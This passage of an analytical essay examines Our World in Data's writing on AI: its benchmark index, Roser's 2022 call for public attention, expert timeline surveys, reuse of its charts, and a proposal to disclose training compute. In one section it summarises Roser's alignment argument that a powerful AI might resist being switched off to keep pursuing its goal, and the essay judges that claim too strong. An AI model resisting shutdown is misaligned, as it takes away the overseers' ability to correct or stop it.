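The index still depends on benchmarks, and developers can train models to do well on those without making them better at other things. It also reduces a model's abilities to a single number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

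In November 2026 the text of Our World in Data's AI topic page mentioned neither the index nor METR's newer results, although the page linked to a longer list of charts. The newest article on the page was Samborska's, from January 2025. The staff did improve the training-compute chart during 2026, but readers who want recent figures on what AI systems can do are better off going directly to Epoch AI and METR.

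## What part has it played in public discussion of AI?

Our World in Data's staff have also argued that AI needs more public attention. Roser made this case in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, which the site published on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought AI might change the world as much as farming and industry had. He wrote that a few people at technology companies were deciding how that would happen, and would continue to do so unless the public became informed and involved.

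### The case Roser made

Roser thinks people find such a change hard to take seriously partly because they first came across the idea in films, so they react much as they would to a prediction of vampires or zombies.

Roser offers two ways to picture powerful AI. The first is human-level AI, which could do the same range of intellectual tasks as people. He finds this comparison useful but misleading, because AI systems fail in ways that people don't. One image generator, for example, drew a photorealistic horse with five legs. The second is transformative AI, which is any system that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The drawback is that no test can confirm a system is transformative until that change has happened. Cotra proposed a measurable version, in which AI raises the growth of world economic output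 to 20–30% a year.

Roser lists harms AI had already caused. For example, Dutch authorities using an AI system wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. But he writes most about the alignment problem, the concern that nobody could control a powerful AI system even if it was harming people.

In his explanation, people give the system a goal, and it causes harm while pursuing that goal because their instructions left out something they care about. The machine doesn't have to become conscious or malicious. Designers can rule out any particular harm they foresee, but they can't foresee them all. They also might not be able to switch the system off. A powerful AI would try to prevent that, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was turned off.

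Roser's claim that such a system "will" do this is too strong, because it assumes that the system pursues its goal consistently and plans far enough ahead to get around its operators. Whether future systems will be like that depends on how people build and train them. Roser admits that a short article can't answer every question, and he recommends a book by Brian Christian and an article by Benjamin Hilton for further reading.

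Roser also thought AI alignment was badly underfunded. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on alignment work in 2020, while companies invested $153 billion in AI. Roser understated the gap when he called the second figure more than 2,000 times as large, since it is between about 3,000 and 15,000 times as large.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Ord's range is a projection from an estimate made in 2017, and the $153 billion presumably includes many companies that were applying existing methods rather than making AI more powerful. But even if only a tenth of the investment went into more powerful systems, that would still be about 300 times Ord's upper figure. The comparison supports Roser's claim that alignment work is neglected, although it doesn't show how much would be enough.

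Roser wrote about AI investment again in March 2023, in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*. Corporate investment in AI was about 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2013, after adjusting for US consumer prices. He reasoned that because AI had improved when resources were small, it should keep improving now that they were large. This is plausible, but each extra dollar may buy less progress than the last, and investors were partly responding to progress that researchers had already made.

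Investment has grown further since then. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts it at $285.88 billion in 2025 for the United States alone, though this may not include the same kinds of investment as Roser's figure. Updating his comparison would also require a new estimate for alignment work.

### When experts expected human-level AI

Roser then asked when all this might happen. In February 2023 he collected the views of 1,128 people in Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023). Of these, 812 were AI experts who had answered one of three surveys between 2018 and 2022. The others were Cotra and 315 users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whose answers appear as one combined forecast.

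The most recent survey, by Katja Grace and her colleagues, asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the 356 experts who answered gave a date before 2061, and 90% gave one within the next 100 years. Grace's team contacted 4,271 people, so about 8% answered this question in full. Roser notes that in similar surveys, people who replied differed only slightly from people who didn't in characteristics such as how often other researchers cited their work. That doesn't rule out a difference in how much they thought about powerful AI.

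The Metaculus users gave even odds of "artificial general intelligence" by 2040. In March 2022 their date had been 2058.

Cotra instead estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and from that how much compute developers would need to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. She then extended past trends to estimate when they could afford it. Her central date was 2050, with plausible scenarios from 2040 to 2090. By 2022 she had moved the central date to 2040.

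Roser warned readers not to make too much of the surveys, because people who know a technology well are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for 50 years, but they flew in 1903. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In an earlier edition of Grace's survey, the average date for machines doing every task was 2061, but experts who were asked about automating every occupation gave 2138.

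He concluded that experts disagreed widely and were very unsure of their own dates, but that most took powerful AI seriously. He thought discussion of the climate, the economy and politics had not caught up, and often left AI out. That conclusion doesn't depend on any particular date being right.

Others have been less careful with such surveys. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) objected to summarising them as the single year by which experts see a 50% chance of full automation. He used the 2023 edition of Grace's survey, in which that year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Of 20 works he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of these dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

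Adamczewski treated the two questions as two wordings of the same question and pooled the answers. He recommends reporting that experts put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Even this summary leaves out a great deal of disagreement, since the middle half of the estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts, which published his analysis, recommended it to readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

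His case against a single year is convincing. The pooling is more doubtful, because when two wordings give dates 69 years apart, a date between them may not reflect anyone's opinion. He is only moderately confident in it too.

The same objection partly applies to Roser's article. His charts show the answers about tasks, but he did report the much later date for occupations in an appendix. He also wrote in an endnote that he wished researchers would also ask when a technology becomes 80% likely.

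These dates are now mainly of historical interest. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. They think an AI system that can replace the world's best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The table compares their forecast for a broader kind of AI with the older forecasts.

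| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical worker | 50% by 2060 |
| Cotra | 2020 | A program has as much impact as the Industrial Revolution | 50% by 2050, later 2040 |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061 |
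| Metaculus | 2022 | A developer announces artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Grace's question covered physical work, while Lifland and colleagues describe their milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Their forecast also reflects the views of a few people rather than a survey, and they published it quickly, warning that their modelling might contain errors. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, such a large speed-up from AI had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

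In November 2026, Our World in Data still wrote on its AI topic page that many experts saw a real chance of human-level AI "within the following decades", and that some expected it much sooner. The second part covers the newer forecasts, so this was not exactly wrong, but it didn't mention that some forecasters were now talking about the following year.

### Reuse and influence

Others can republish this work easily because the Creative Commons licence requires only credit. According to Our World in Data's *Latest*, the licence doesn't cover other people's charts and data, and people need permission to reuse the software.

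The World Economic Forum republished Roser's timelines article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. According to the summary at the top, 90% of those working in the field "believe it's plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. In fact, 90% of the experts in one survey gave a date within 100 years for an even chance of human-level AI, which is a stronger claim about a narrower group. The technology site Singularity Hub has also republished Roser's writing.

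Other organisations have also reused the charts without the articles. Phillips Library's *History of AI*, a guide to ChatGPT for students and teachers, includes the training-compute chart and an early version of the test-score chart. The Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical Christian network, used the test scores in *What Does it Mean to Be Human?* with the message that AI now surpasses human performance in many tasks, which the benchmarks alone don't establish.

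A chart in Will Henshall's TIME magazine article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023) credits its data to Epoch, the earlier name of Epoch AI, "via Our World in Data". Henshall also drew on Epoch's research and interviewed its director, Jaime Sevilla, who expected training compute to keep growing quickly for a while. Our World in Data helped to spread the figures, but Henshall might well have found them without it.

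These users are media outlets, a library and private organisations. It is unclear how much governments have relied on the AI charts in their own reports.

Reuse of the material shows that people found it helpful, or at least convenient and free, but not that it changed anyone's mind. An experiment comparing people who had read the articles with people who hadn't might show whether it did, and an official who acted on one of the articles might provide evidence of influence on policy. The site's large total readership isn't evidence of either, because most visitors may have come for other topics.

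Public attitudes to AI have changed since Roser began writing about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026) compared five US surveys. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked, in 2021, concern outweighed excitement by only about two to one.

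That change is poor evidence of Roser's influence. Hundreds of millions of people started using AI over those years, and far larger news organisations covered it. Pew also changed its wording. In 2021 it gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have affected the answers. Roser had also asked for people to be informed, and a question about their feelings doesn't measure that.

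The article is a careful summary of opinion, though. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out online polls that anyone can join, which can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3% agreed. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, although the questions differed. In the Pew survey among them, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were concerned.

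Roser slightly overstates the result of another poll, in which Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". He takes the 73% who were somewhat or very concerned to believe that the risk exists. But the question itself mentioned the danger, and people can be somewhat concerned about a risk without having decided that it is real.

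### A call for companies to publish their compute

Roser ended that article by saying that the AI industry would have to take these worries much more seriously if it wanted the public's trust. On 7 December, his colleagues Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish how much compute they use to train their models. They quoted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had both recently spoken in favour of openness.

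Their main reason is that compute and better methods, which they call "know-how", face different limits. More compute requires chips, data centres and electricity, and a new chip factory or power plant can take years to build. If AI has improved mainly through compute, shortages could eventually slow progress. Know-how has no such bottleneck, so progress that depends on it could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, since better machines can grow an economy much further than longer working hours, which soon reach a limit.

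Outsiders can't tell which matters more, partly because the compute figures are missing. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the models have no figure on the site's chart, and that these are mostly the leading ones. No leading model has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. Yet she writes that the companies already know the numbers, because they have to report them to regulators.

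Published figures would help a good deal. Epoch AI's least certain estimates could be off by a factor of thirty, and on the average figures that Ho and colleagues calculated, an error that large could make a company's methods look nearly two years ahead or behind. But to settle the question, researchers would also need a better estimate of how much extra compute improves capability.

Companies are likely to object that the figures are commercial secrets. If a strong model had a low compute figure, rivals would learn that a method needing less compute exists, even if they didn't learn what it was. Companies also guard related information. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing did not reveal how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power. A single compute total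 per model would reveal much less than such payments or contracts would. Kaplan had also spoken about training compute three days before the article, which showed that Anthropic was willing to say something.

The figures might not be comparable either. Kevin Lacker, a reader who commented on Ritchie's post, expected companies to count FLOP in different ways and noted that operations on old and new chips are not equivalent. Regulators could address much of this with rules on, for instance, whether to count reinforcement learning and failed training runs. A harder problem is that a model's training compute leaves out the experiments that led to the model.

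Lifland (2026) had proposed a broader scheme a month earlier in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide all their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. This would cover the experiments without relying on the companies' word. It would also be far more intrusive, and Lifland wants it as a first step towards slowing AI development. The proposal from Our World in Data is easier to adopt, and people can support it without agreeing that AI should slow down.

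### Should a publisher of data advocate?

Some readers may still feel that a site they use for figures should not campaign. Its charts are valuable partly because people who disagree about politics can all rely on them. If the staff take sides, readers who disagree with them may wonder how they chose the data. The staff also depend on the industry they are criticising, since Our World in Data takes its figures on generative AI use from Microsoft. And they would benefit from the disclosures they are asking for, because better numbers would improve their charts.

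On the other hand, the people who maintain a chart know better than most what is missing from it. If they kept quiet, readers might mistake a chart full of rough estimates for a solid record. Choosing topics is never neutral anyway, and Roser founded the publication because he thought people knew too little about the world's large problems.

Advocacy is easiest to justify when the demand is for data. More complete compute figures would help both people who fear AI and those who think the fears are exaggerated, and anyone can check the gaps on the chart without accepting the proposal. Roser's 2022 essay warrants more caution. He called for public funding of AI safety and hoped more people would make it their career, and both appeals rest on a judgement about risk that the site's charts can't confirm. He wrote in the first person and gave his sources, so readers can see that the essay is his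 opinion. Such care is easily lost when others republish the work, as in the World Economic Forum's summary of his timelines article.
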